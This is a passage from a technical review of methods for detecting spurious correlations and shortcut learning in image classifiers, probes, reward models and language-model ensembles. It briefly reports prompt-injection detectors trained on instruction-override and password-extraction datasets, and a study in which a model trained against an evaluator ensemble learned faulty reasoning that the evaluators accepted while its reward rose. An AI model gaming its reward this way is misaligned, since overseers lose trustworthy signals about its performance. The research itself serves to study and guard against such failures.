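The researchers then raised the share of conflicting examples in CelebA and CheXpert to 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, which lowers the correlation in the data to 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The figures for CelebA are less certain because the last two steps require at least 1,500 blond men and the training pool had only 1,374. Worst-group accuracy rose and the partial correlation fell, as expected if OSCAR responds to the strength of the shortcut. The plain correlation r_ta changed much less.

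On CheXpert the partial correlation fell towards zero, but on CelebA it became negative. Achara and colleagues suggest that the negative values reflect an attribute confined to a few parts of the image, such as the lower face. A simpler possibility is that the formula magnifies small differences in the correlations. As the test model's data become more balanced, its profile approaches the balanced model's and r_tb approaches 1, so the denominator becomes very small. With r_tb at 0.99 and r_ab at 0.7, changing r_ta from 0.65 to 0.73 moves ρ from −0.43 to 0.37. The researchers trained each model only once, except in a separate check of stability, so small differences of this kind could affect the results.

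They also tested whether the regions OSCAR identifies affect predictions. In the CelebA ResNet-50, reducing the weight of regions associated with gender and increasing the weight of regions associated with hair raised worst-group accuracy from 20.8% to 74.8%. With randomly shuffled weights, it was 21.1% on average. On the X-rays, the same procedure raised worst-group accuracy from 25.9% to 30.3% for one network but lowered it from 34.6% to 33.4% for the other. These results are good evidence that OSCAR finds the right regions in faces, but only weak evidence that it does so in X-rays.

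OSCAR needs the attribute's value for every training image, and a developer with those values can compute the correlation in the data by counting. OSCAR adds evidence about whether a model relies on the attribute and, if so, where in the image.

### Encoding an attribute and relying on it

The last two columns of the table come from a simpler and more common check, in which the researchers trained a linear classifier to predict the attribute from the test model's internal features. The score is the probability that this classifier ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. In four of the five rows, the score hardly depends on whether the training data were skewed, although the models trained on skewed data had much lower worst-group accuracy on CelebA and CheXpert. The score may not reflect this difference because a model can encode gender very clearly without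 using it to predict hair colour.

Brown and colleagues designed a test for this distinction in *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI Using Shortcut Testing* (2023), which holds the training data fixed and varies how strongly the models encode the attribute. Each network has a second output that predicts the attribute, and training can push the shared features to encode it more or less strongly. If the models become less fair as they encode more of the attribute, that is evidence of a shortcut. If fairness stays the same, the models probably don't rely on the attribute in a harmful way, even though they encode it. Achara and colleagues report that Brown and colleagues found both situations in clinical tasks, where models often encoded age or sex but this did not always cause unfair predictions.

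Shortcut testing measures how much a model relies on a shortcut, so a pass gives little information about the dataset. In the two-feature example, a network that encodes both features but outputs c would pass.

Achara and colleagues also tried a method inspired by this test that needs less compute. Instead of training new models, they removed from a trained model's features the single direction that best predicted the attribute. This barely changed the predictions, even for models with a clear shortcut. They conclude that the attribute was spread over many directions, so removing one is a poor substitute for training a series of models.

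### Passing one classifier's altered images to another

Heatmaps show where a model finds its evidence but not what the evidence is. Two classifiers could rely on the same part of a face for different reasons. Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment*, compare classifiers by altering the image. They compress a photograph with an autoencoder, move the compressed version in the direction that lowers one classifier's score, and decode the result into a new photograph. They then give both photographs to a second classifier and compute

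relative change = (change in the second classifier's score) / (change in the first classifier's score)

A relative change near 1 means that removing the first classifier's evidence also removes the second's. In one check, adding 0.3 times the score of a classifier for arched eyebrows to the score of a classifier for smiling raised the relative change for eyebrows from 0.01 to 0.97 on an example photograph.

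They applied the method to 40 classifiers of facial attributes trained on CelebA and compared the results with the correlations between the training labels. Many of the relationships matched, but some did not. Although the labels "male" and "big nose" were strongly correlated, altering the evidence for one had little effect on the other. The classifiers for "pointy nose" and "smiling" shared a great deal of evidence, even though their labels were only weakly correlated. Estimating label correlations from these classifiers would have given too low a value for the first pair and too high a value for the second.

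The second mismatch may arise partly because the 40 classifiers differ only in their last layer, so they all draw on the same internal features. Separately trained networks might overlap less.

### Coefficients that depend on one dataset

When training data come from several sources, a developer can leave out one source at a time and see what changes. Fomin (2026) did this in *When Benchmarks Lie* with classifiers that detect malicious prompts, such as attempts to override a language model's instructions. The training data came from 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts in total, 47% of them malicious. Many of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely benign, so any feature that identifies one of them, such as the layout of an email, also predicts the label.

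The linear classifiers took a language model's internal activations as input. On held-out prompts from the same datasets, a classifier based on Llama-3.1-8B ranked a random malicious prompt above a random benign one 99.6% of the time. When Fomin tested it on datasets left out of training, the figure fell to 91.2%. The drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points across the four language models tested.

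To find the features responsible, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, which converts the activations into a much larger set of features that are mostly inactive and easier to interpret. Let w_j be the coefficient of feature j in a classifier trained on everything, and w_j^(−i) its coefficient when dataset i is left out. The feature's retention is

r_j = minᵢ w_j^(−i) / w_j

If a feature's coefficient is 4 in the full classifier and falls to 0.4 when one dataset is missing, its retention is at most 0.1. Fomin calls a feature a "dataset shortcut" if its retention is below 0.5. Among the 50 features with the largest coefficients, 14 (28%) were shortcuts for Llama-3.1-8B and 22 (44%) for Gemma-3-27B.

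These shares depend heavily on the cutoff. For Llama, a cutoff of 0.3 gives 14% and a cutoff of 0.7 gives 56%. The shares also depend on how many features one examines, ranging from 25% of the top 20 to 43% of the top 200.

A simpler check would have missed six of the 14 Llama features. These six were active much more often on malicious prompts than on benign ones, which makes them look like real signs of an attack, but their coefficients depended on a single dataset.

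Retention measures how much a correlation varies between sources, not how strong it is. In the two-feature example, assume that each dataset has balanced labels and that c is equally reliable in all of them. If s matches the label in 90% of examples in every dataset, leaving one dataset out doesn't change the coefficient of s, so its retention is 1. The method therefore can't detect a spurious feature that all the sources share. Now suppose instead that one dataset supplies 80% of the examples and s always matches the label there, but s is random in the other datasets. Over all the data, s still matches the label in 90% of examples, so the correlation is 0.8 in both cases. But without the large dataset the coefficient of s is zero, so its retention is zero too.

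A legitimate feature can also have low retention. Mosscap, a dataset of attempts to extract a secret password, accounted for six of the 14 shortcuts. All its prompts contain the same system message about the password, which is an artefact of the dataset. But trying to extract a password is a real form of attack, and a feature that detects it would lose its coefficient if the main source of examples were missing.

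Removing all 14 features barely changed the average ranking score on left-out datasets, from 0.867 to 0.866. Fomin therefore does not claim that these features cause the drop, and suggests that other features make up for them. One reason to expect this is that prompts probably contain many redundant clues to their source. A classifier trained to name a prompt's dataset was right 96.6% of the time, against 5.6% for guessing.

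### Class-by-class gaps in 89 models

In *Spuriosity Rankings*, Moayeri, Wang and colleagues (2022) compared a much more varied set of 89 existing image classifiers to see whether they share the same weaknesses.

They began with one adversarially trained ResNet-50. Adversarial training exposes a network to images altered to fool it, which makes its internal features easier to interpret. For each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, they took the five internal features that contributed most to the class score. People looked at the images that activated each feature most strongly and judged whether it responded to the object or to something else. They marked 630 of the 5,000 class-feature pairs as spurious, spread over 357 classes. The judgement depends on the class, so a feature that responds to flowers is core for "daisy" and spurious for "monarch butterfly".

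The researchers then scored every image in those classes by how strongly it activates the spurious features:

spuriosity(x) = average over spurious features i of ( rᵢ(x) − μᵢ ) / σᵢ

Here rᵢ(x) is the activation of feature i on the image, and μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of that activation within the class. For example, images of otters get high scores if the otter is in water and low scores if it is on land. A model's spurious gap for a class is its accuracy on the ten highest-scoring validation images minus its accuracy on the ten lowest-scoring.

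All 89 models had a positive gap on average, mostly between 10 and 30 percentage points. The models also tended to have larger gaps on the same classes, with an average pairwise correlation of 0.69 over the 357 classes. The variance between classes, averaging over models, was 3.1 times the variance between models, averaging over classes. Moayeri and colleagues conclude that what a model is trained on influences its bias far more than how it is trained.

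This suggests that the class-by-class pattern mostly comes from something the models have in common, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to learn about a dataset from a set of models. But all the models except the CLIP models were trained on ImageNet, so the result shows that changing the method had a limited effect and does not show how much changing the data would matter. The CLIP models, which were not trained on ImageNet labels, did better on images that lacked the spurious cue than the trend for the other models predicted, as expected if the training data matters.

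The models are also tested on the same photographs, which inflates the agreement between them. Each class gap is computed from 20 photographs, so if accuracy is around 75%, its standard error is about 19 percentage points. Much of that error is common to all the models, because an unusually difficult photograph is difficult for most of them. This also affects the comparison of variances, since a class average depends on 20 photographs and a model average on 7,140. Repeating the analysis with separate photographs for each model would show how much of the 0.69 remains.

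The finding is compatible with the large effect of training settings that Sagawa and colleagues found on Waterbirds, because a training method can raise or lower a model's overall reliance on spurious features while leaving the order of the classes much the same.

A class gap is still an unreliable measure of a spurious correlation, because it can have the wrong sign. In 15.7% of classes, models did worse when the spurious cue was present. Average accuracy on "car wheel" was 54.2 points lower for the images with the highest spuriosity. These images show a large part of a car, which predicts "car wheel" but predicts the car classes even better. Some images in the classes with wrong-sign gaps are also mislabelled or show several objects.

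*Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) distinguishes cues of this kind, which point to one other class, from weaker cues that point to several, and reports that ensembling helps with images that contain the weaker cues. This fits Hidayat's results with digits on shuffled backgrounds, where averaging networks helped little if they all gave the same wrong answer.

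### Accuracy on the line

A large set of models also allows a test that needs no list of spurious features. The developer measures each model's accuracy on held-out data from the training sources (in-distribution) and on data from elsewhere (out-of-distribution), and plots one against the other. On many benchmarks the points lie close to a rising line. Miller and colleagues described this pattern in 2021 and called it accuracy on the line. In the version that Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, use, it holds if there is a number a for which every model f satisfies

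| Φ⁻¹(acc_ID(f)) − a · Φ⁻¹(acc_OOD(f)) | ≤ ε

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which stretches out differences between accuracies near 0% and 100%, and ε is a small tolerance. The line rises if a is positive and falls if it is negative.

Many researchers took the rising line as evidence that harmful spurious correlations are rare in practice. They reasoned that if models improved in-distribution accuracy by using features that fail elsewhere, the models with the highest in-distribution accuracy would do worse on new data, and the line would fall.

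The two-feature example shows a gap in this argument. If each predictor in a population outputs s for some share of inputs and c for the rest, and s becomes a coin flip out of distribution, then all of them lie on a straight line between the predictor that always outputs s and the one that always outputs c.

| Share of training examples where each feature matches | Predictor that outputs c (in, out) | Predictor that outputs s (in, out) | Line |
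|---|---|---|---|
| c 95%, s 90% | 95%, 95% | 90%, 50% | Rises |
| c 90%, s 95% | 90%, 90% | 95%, 50% | Falls |

The spurious correlation is strong in both rows, at 0.8 and 0.9. The line rises in the first row because the core feature is the better predictor there, so models that rely on it more are more accurate both in and out of distribution. The line falls only when relying more on the spurious feature improves in-distribution accuracy. A rising line is therefore evidence against that kind of harmful correlation, but the data may still contain other kinds.

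The result also depends on which models are compared. Salaudeen and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Teney and colleagues that tested a more diverse set of models and found no strong rising line in some real datasets.

### Searching for subsets where the line falls

Salaudeen and colleagues raise a different objection. An out-of-distribution test set usually mixes many kinds of example, and a rising line for the whole set could hide a falling one for a part of it. Their method, OODSelect, searches for such a part. It starts from a table that records which of N models classify each of d test examples correctly. For a chosen size S, it looks for the S examples that minimise

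corr( acc_ID, acc_OOD on the selected examples )

where the correlation runs over the models and both accuracies have gone through Φ⁻¹. There are far too many subsets to check them all, so the method gives each example a weight between 0 and 1, adds the penalty λ(S − sum of the weights)², and improves the weights by gradient descent.

The researchers trained between 710 and 4,200 models for each dataset, using many architectures and settings. They used 60% of the models to select the examples, 20% to choose the best run of the search, and 20% to compute the final correlation. For each dataset, the table shows the largest subset they report with a correlation of −0.3 or lower.

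| Test set | Examples | Correlation, all examples | Subset size | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, any finding or none | 71,433 | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| CivilComments, toxic or not | 52,823 | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17 tissue slides, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| VLCS, everyday objects | 2,656 | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
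| Camelyon17 tissue slides, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Terra Incognita, wildlife cameras | 6,122 | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| PACS, sketches of objects | 3,929 | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | 0.35 |

Elsewhere in the paper, the correlation for the X-ray subset is −0.60. Smaller subsets often had much stronger negative correlations, such as −0.99 for 30,000 of the X-rays.

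The last column gives the rank correlation, which uses only the order of the models, so a few unusual models can't dominate it. Salaudeen and colleagues say that using this measure doesn't change their conclusions. That is fair for five of the seven test sets. For hospital 5 and PACS, however, the rank correlation is positive, so the falling line depends on a small number of models. They acknowledge that the PACS subset may be too small to be informative.

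The subset sizes are also rough. For hospital 4, the search found a correlation of −0.99 with 5,000 examples but 0.07 with 2,500, although a smaller subset with a strongly negative correlation almost certainly exists. A better search might also find larger subsets.

### Whether the search creates what it finds

Any method that searches tens of thousands of examples for a pattern can find one by chance. The paper includes several checks against this. Random subsets of the same sizes as those in the table had correlations between 0.79 and 0.99, so sampling fewer examples does not reverse the line. Small subsets of the most frequently misclassified examples mostly had correlations near zero, so the selected examples are not just the hardest ones. Most importantly, the final correlations come from models not used in the selection. The result also held, with some change in strength, when the models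 used for selection and testing came from different architecture families.

These checks show that better models tend to do worse on the selected examples, and that this holds for models the search never used. They do not show that the examples share a spurious feature, because the researchers held out models but not examples. Every reported correlation was computed on the same images or comments that the search selected for their negative correlation.

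Label errors could produce the same result. In a task with two labels, a model that predicts the true label with probability a will match a wrong label with probability 1 − a. Better models therefore score lower on mislabelled examples, and the same pattern will appear in any new set of models. The comparison with the most misclassified examples doesn't rule this out, because an example that nearly every model fails on contributes almost nothing to the correlation. The mislabelled examples that matter here are those where weaker models sometimes match the wrong label.

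The size of a subset can also overstate how many examples cause a reversal in the models' ranking. For example, a test set of 10,000 images might contain 5,000 that every model classifies correctly, 4,800 on which accuracy equals the model's general ability a, and 200 on which accuracy is 1 − a. Over the whole set, a model with a = 0.9 scores 93.4% and one with a = 0.7 scores 84.2%. On a subset made up of the 200 reversed images and the 5,000 easy ones, the better model scores 96.5% and the worse one 97.3%, so the rank correlation is −1. This subset makes up 52% of the test set, but the images that cause the reversal make up only 2%. A correlation ignores how steep the line is, so a search can add neutral examples to a subset with little effect on the correlation. The chest X-rays that cause the reversal in the selected subset therefore make up at most 77% of the test set, and their share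 may be far smaller.

Salaudeen and colleagues looked for signs that the subsets are meaningful. Subsets of different sizes overlapped more than random ones would, but this is expected when the same search runs on the same table of results. The X-ray collection includes patient records, which differed between the selected subset and the full set. For example, 68% of the subset had the label "Pleural Other", compared with 61% overall. The difference is statistically significant but too small to explain why the line reverses. For the photographs, they used language and vision models to describe what set the selected images apart. They got descriptions such as frost and motion blur, but report that these were not consistent or robust.

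Vision-language models that had not been trained on these tasks had positive correlations of 0.62 or more on the selected examples. If label errors were the whole explanation, one might expect better vision-language models to do worse on these examples too. But an image that every trained model gets right may still be difficult for some vision-language models, so the neutral examples in a subset could produce a positive correlation by themselves.

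Salaudeen and colleagues write in the preprint's abstract that the rising line "is often" an artefact of combining different examples. In the abstract in the NeurIPS proceedings, they write that it "can be", which is closer to what the experiments support.

A stronger test would hold out examples as well as models. Researchers could run the search on half of the test set, train a classifier to recognise the selected examples from their content, and use it to find similar examples in the other half. If better models also did worse on those, the subset would share a recognisable feature, and researchers could then inspect the examples to find out whether that feature is spurious.

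## Text classifiers, probes and reward models

Comparing separately trained models is most informative when they have learned different things. This is hard to arrange with text, because developers build most text predictors from a small number of pretrained language models, usually in one of three ways.

- A linear probe leaves the language model as it is. The model reads a passage, and the probe takes the activations h at one layer and computes w · h + b. Training fits only the weights w and the constant b, and the sign of the result gives the label.
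- A fine-tuned classifier also changes the weights of the language model, so training can alter how the model represents the passage.
- A reward model gives a score r(x, y) to a response y to a prompt x. Developers fine-tune it on pairs of responses in which someone preferred one to the other, usually assuming that response A beats response B with probability 1 / (1 + exp(r(x, B) − r(x, A))). Another language model then learns to write responses with high scores.

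### Contests between 37 text features

In a 2026 study of feature strength, researchers tested what probes and fine-tuned classifiers learn when two features are completely correlated. In one case, every training passage was either code with Spanish text or English prose. A classifier could separate these by language or by the presence of code. It sorted passages by language when tested on Spanish prose and English code, where the two rules give opposite answers.

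They repeated this with 37 binary features. Some were superficial, such as capital letters or "leetspeak" (digits in place of letters), and others concerned content, such as lying, harmful advice or sycophancy (going along with a user's false claim). The researchers could build passages for 663 of the 666 possible pairs. Each pair can be correlated in two directions, for example Spanish with code or Spanish with prose, which gives 1,326 contests. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote most of the passages, Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked their features, and the main classifiers used Qwen3-1.7B, a 1.7-billion-parameter language model.

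The margin D(A, B) is the average log-odds that the classifier gives to feature A's answer over feature B's on the two combinations left out of training. A margin of 5 means odds of about 148 to 1, and decisive contests often had margins between 5 and 20. The researchers then gave each feature a single strength s, so that

D(A, B) ≈ s_A − s_B

They chose the strengths by least squares, minimising the sum of (D(A, B) − (s_A − s_B))² over the measured pairs. If every pair is measured, a feature's strength is its total margin over all the others divided by the number of features. Only differences between strengths matter, as with Elo ratings in chess. If language beat tone by 5 and tone beat lying by 2, the model would predict that language beats lying by 7.

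To test the model, the researchers left out one pair at a time, refitted the strengths and predicted the missing margin.

| | Fine-tuned classifiers | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance in held-out margins explained (R²) | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Winner predicted correctly | 92.4% | 96.5% |
| If A beats B and B beats C, A beats C | 98.4% | 99.7% |

A short calculation shows why strengths should add up for probes. Suppose feature A moves the average activation by +a or −a, and feature B moves it by +b or −b. The two training classes then lie at a + b and −(a + b), and a simple probe points along a + b. A test passage with A present and B absent lies at a − b, so its score is

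(a + b) · (a − b) = ‖a‖² − ‖b‖²

The strength of a feature is therefore the squared size of the shift it causes. The measured shifts predicted the strengths well for probes, but less well for fine-tuned classifiers.

Both features correlated perfectly with the label in all 1,326 contests, so the differences in strength reflect what Hermann and colleagues call availability, not how well each feature predicts the label.

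### A blind spot shared by one type of predictor

Leetspeak and language were among the strongest features. Lying, harmful advice, sycophancy and a writer's references to being an AI were among the weakest. The rankings from probes and fine-tuned classifiers correlated at 0.63, which the researchers describe as weak.

A developer who uses an ensemble of probes to find out which features predict a label can miss some of them. If every lie in the training data is also written in a flat tone, all the probes will probably learn the tone. They will then agree with each other on new passages, and none of them will show that lying also predicted the label.

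Using several language models adds little variety. On a sample of 100 pairs, the probe ranking from Qwen3-1.7B had a correlation of 0.98 to 0.99 with the rankings from four other models, two of them from different developers. For fine-tuned classifiers, the correlations were 0.82 to 0.92. A developer who wants variety should therefore mix probes with fine-tuned classifiers before adding probes on more models. The mixture could still miss lying, which was weak under both methods.

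Changing the seed mainly matters when two features have similar strengths. In those cases, retraining a classifier on the same data sometimes changed which feature it relied on, much as Murali and colleagues saw with image features of similar depth. But about 40% of these fine-tuning runs failed and gave nearly every passage the same label. A developer could mistake the disagreement caused by these failures for evidence of a second feature.

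The members of an ensemble can also be given different instructions. When the prompt named the weaker feature, fine-tuned classifiers usually moved towards it, whereas probes hardly moved. Making the losing feature more intense, for example by filling a passage with outrageous lies, shifted the margin by an average of 3.7 for fine-tuned classifiers and 0.22 for probes. Safety-related features, especially harmful advice, were also stronger when the researchers fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter model. The study did not test ensembles with varied instructions, but its results suggest that fine-tuned members would differ more than probes.

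The researchers rate their work slightly below the rigour of a mid-programme update from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. People designed the experiments, but AI agents wrote and ran much of the code, and nobody reviewed it in detail. The researchers put the chance that their overall story is correct at about 80% and think it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong.

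Their main worry is how the language model generated the passages, which they only spot-checked. If it expressed some features faintly, those features would look weak for that reason alone. Passage length, topic and layout predicted the winner no better than chance, or only slightly better, which rules out some simpler explanations.

The strengths also apply only to complete correlation. Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, varied how often a cue appeared in film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. With a cue in 99% of the training examples, Gemma 3 1B's accuracy on sentences without the cue was 60.2% if the cue was capitalisation and 84.2% if it was a speaker's label such as "Speaker 1". Probes could detect the speaker's label easily, but its direction in the activations was nearly perpendicular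 to the direction for sentiment. Singh concludes that a cue does harm when the two directions align. However, the speaker's label still caused Llama 3.2 1B's accuracy to differ by about 30 percentage points between sentences with and without the cue, so a small overlap between the directions is poor evidence that a cue is harmless.

### Ensembles that look for truth without labels

Developers sometimes want a probe for truth on questions that people can't answer reliably. Unsupervised elicitation tries to get accurate answers from a language model without correct labels. A related approach, easy-to-hard generalisation, trains on easy questions with known answers and applies the result to harder ones. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such methods find truth or just the feature most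 salient to the model.

Their probes use pairs of prompts. The model reads each claim once with "True" or "Yes" after it and once with "False" or "No", which gives activations φ⁺ and φ⁻. After subtracting the average activation of each version, the probe scores the claim by

w · (φ⁺ − φ⁻)

One method chooses w so that the two versions get confident and opposite scores. Another uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction in which the differences vary most. Truth can satisfy either criterion, but so can any other property that divides the claims clearly.

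Canavan and colleagues created such a property using school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. They picked one solution at random and gave it an extra feature. In one version, the prompt mentioned a professor whose answer matched that solution. In others, the solution had extra punctuation or a different tense. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points when the prompt mentioned the professor. For most methods, it changed by less than 5 points with the extra punctuation and by less than 2 with the different tense.

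The professor's opinion was chosen at random, so it had no correlation with the correct answer. The methods could still follow it because training without labels didn't penalise this. A developer who sees an unsupervised probe track a feature therefore can't conclude that the feature predicts the truth in the dataset.

Two other datasets already contained competing features. Statements in LIAR, a collection of political claims, have labels for factual correctness and political leaning, which are uncorrelated. Comments in Civil Comments can be toxic, sexually explicit or both. Most methods followed political leaning when the prompt was about factual correctness, and toxicity when it was about sexual explicitness.

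Canavan and colleagues used ensembles of 128 or 256 probes in the hope that at least one would find the intended feature. The probes either had random directions or came from successive principal components. They combined the probes' scores in two ways.

- Consensus weighting adds the probes one at a time. A new probe gets a weight of 1 if it agrees with the current ensemble on more than half of the training examples and −1 otherwise.
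- Easy-to-hard weighting tests each probe on simple labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger. Its weight is proportional to exp((A − 0.5)/0.1), where A is the probability that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one.

Consensus weighting stops probes from cancelling out, but it also strengthens whatever they share, which is probably the most salient feature. Easy-to-hard weighting uses some information about truth. If one probe had A = 0.9 and the other 127 were at chance, that probe would get 30% of the total weight. This helps only if the probe that detects truth in number comparisons also detects it in the harder task.

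On LIAR, ensembles of PCA probes were the only methods that followed factual correctness more closely than political leaning, possibly because leaning dominated the first component while a later component carried more information about truth. The same ensembles did not solve the problem on Civil Comments. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) reports that ensembles improve performance "occasionally (but not reliably)". These ensembles lacked an advantage present in ACE's tampering tests, where the developers knew in which direction the members should disagree.

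### Reward models with a shared base

Reward models have human preferences as labels, but ensembles of them can still share errors. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained the language model T5 five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which also changed the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same preferences, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. These 25 had almost equal accuracy on held-out preferences. For example, the largest models for summarising Reddit posts averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

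The models agreed less on new responses. When two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 responses, they chose different ones more than half the time. Models from the same pretraining run agreed more, including on responses that models from other runs scored lower. If an ensemble's members differ only in the fine-tuning seed, their disagreement therefore underestimates the uncertainty in the ensemble's scores.

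The researchers also used ensembles of five reward models to select summaries. A separate, larger reward model preferred the selected summary to an ordinary one 90% of the time when the ensemble members had different pretraining seeds, 87.3% when only their fine-tuning seeds differed, and 85.3% when a single reward model was used instead of an ensemble.

Reward models pretrained from different seeds still shared some errors. When a chatbot was trained against each of three of the five ensemble members, or against the full ensemble, about half of its answers were lists. Summaries became twice as long and copied more from the original post. But when the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, which left fewer details to get wrong.

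The lists matter most for estimating spurious correlation. About 8% of preferred responses in the training data were lists, and so were about 8% of rejected ones, so people must have chosen the list about half the time when only one response in a pair was a list. List format had almost no overall correlation with preference, yet several reward models pushed the chatbot towards lists. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way when responses move far from the training data. An ensemble may therefore reward a feature that people did not prefer in its training data.

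Some shared tendencies come from pretraining. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had reward models score single words as answers to questions such as "What is the greatest thing ever?" Reward models built on Llama tended to give higher scores to words about achievement and freedom than those built on Gemma, which favoured words about love and relationships. The difference remained when both kinds of model had the same preference data and training procedure, and it also appeared in the underlying language models. The members of an ensemble built only on Gemma would therefore all tend to score words about love highly, and a developer might wrongly attribute this to the preference data.

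*RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that reward models slightly favour text from their own base model, and that training them on preferences from the Tulu project makes them favour Tulu's responses more. Training reward models on each combination of several base models and several preference datasets would help to separate the influence of the base model from that of the preference data.

Combining base models doesn't always solve the problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model on mathematics problems, using the average score from four evaluators of different model families as the reward. Accuracy improved at first, then fell while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned patterns of faulty reasoning that most of the evaluators accepted.

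### How often language models make the same mistakes

Large comparisons show that shared errors are common among language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second. Random choices among the wrong answers would have matched 33% and 13% of the time. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

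Random choice is a low standard, because some wrong answers are tempting to almost any model. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this with 38 models and ten benchmarks. For each pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how often wrong answers to a question would coincide anyway. They then computed

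κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where agreement is the share of cases with at least one wrong model in which both give the same wrong answer. The average κ was 0.17 for the pairs whose writing shared the most structure, as measured by how well their texts compress together, and 0.09 for the pairs that shared the least. Shared errors thus remain after the correction, but they are smaller than the raw figures suggest.

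Several researchers convert the correlation into an effective number of members. If k predictors have an average correlation ρ between their errors, then

k_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

An ensemble's effective number of members is the number of independent predictors whose average error rate would vary as much from sample to sample as the ensemble's. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured a correlation of 0.39 among nine language models judging how two sentences relate, which gives 2.2 effective members. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise this number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. All nine models gave the same label to 319 of 1,000 items, and 29 of those labels differed from the majority label of 100 human annotators.

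*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared groups of language models on picking the better response in each of 400 pairs.

| Group | Members | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models, two prompts each | 10 | 63% | 0.18 | 3.8 |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 3 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| The same three and three Gemini models | 6 | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 |
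| Those six and the five open models | 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 |

The high correlation among the best models may partly reflect mistakes in the benchmark. If 3% of the reference labels were wrong and the models otherwise made independent errors on 5% of pairs, their recorded errors would have a correlation of 0.33. With true error rates of 37%, the same mislabelling would give a correlation of only 0.01. Hossain and colleagues found that label noise had little effect, but they tested this on the ten weaker judges, where little effect is expected.

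The evidence is mixed on whether models with common origins share more errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same architecture did. Hossain and colleagues found that models from the same family shared fewer errors on one dataset and more on another. In *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026), shared errors exceeded the level expected if errors were independent by 10.3 points for models with a common pretraining lineage and 11.6 points for the others. Choosing models from different companies is therefore an unreliable way to get independent errors. Varying the training seed is no better, since two judges that differed only in their seed had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

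When many members of an ensemble share an error, another member may still answer correctly. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Without labels, a developer can't tell which member to trust when the majority is wrong.

### What shared errors do to estimates from disagreement

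Suppose two predictors choose between two labels, each is wrong on a share e of examples, and their errors have correlation ρ. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens with probability

2e(1 − e)(1 − ρ)

A developer who assumes that errors are independent would set ρ to zero and solve for e. The table shows the result when the true error rate is 10%, which is the rate for predictors that rely on a feature whose correlation with the label is 0.8.

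| True error correlation | Disagreement rate | Inferred error rate | Inferred correlation of the feature with the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.0% | 10.0% | 0.80 |
| 0.21 | 14.2% | 7.7% | 0.85 |
| 0.39 | 11.0% | 5.8% | 0.88 |
| 0.56 | 7.9% | 4.1% | 0.92 |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |

The feature that the predictors rely on appears better when they share more errors. Adding members with the same error correlation leaves the average disagreement between pairs unchanged, so a larger ensemble estimates that disagreement more precisely but doesn't correct for the shared errors. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) similarly notes that disagreement reveals errors specific to one judge but not an error that all judges share.

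Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure accuracy and shared errors directly. This works for judges if the trusted examples resemble the cases they will face. Choosing the examples is harder for a spurious correlation, because if the correlation holds throughout the training data, trusted examples from the same source won't contradict it and can't show which ensemble members follow the shortcut.

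## What the training data cannot settle, and how suspected features are tested

Nothing measured from the training data, or from a set of predictors trained on it, can show which feature is spurious. In the two-feature example, swapping the names of c and s leaves the training examples the same, so any training method would produce the same predictors. Every range of reliance, and any other statistic, is therefore unchanged.

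*ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) gives a version of this argument in which a dataset mixes examples from two equally common environments, such as two hospitals, without recording each example's environment. Two different processes could have produced this dataset. The table shows how often each feature matches the label.

| Process and feature | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
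| A, feature 1 (core) | 75% | 75% | 75% |
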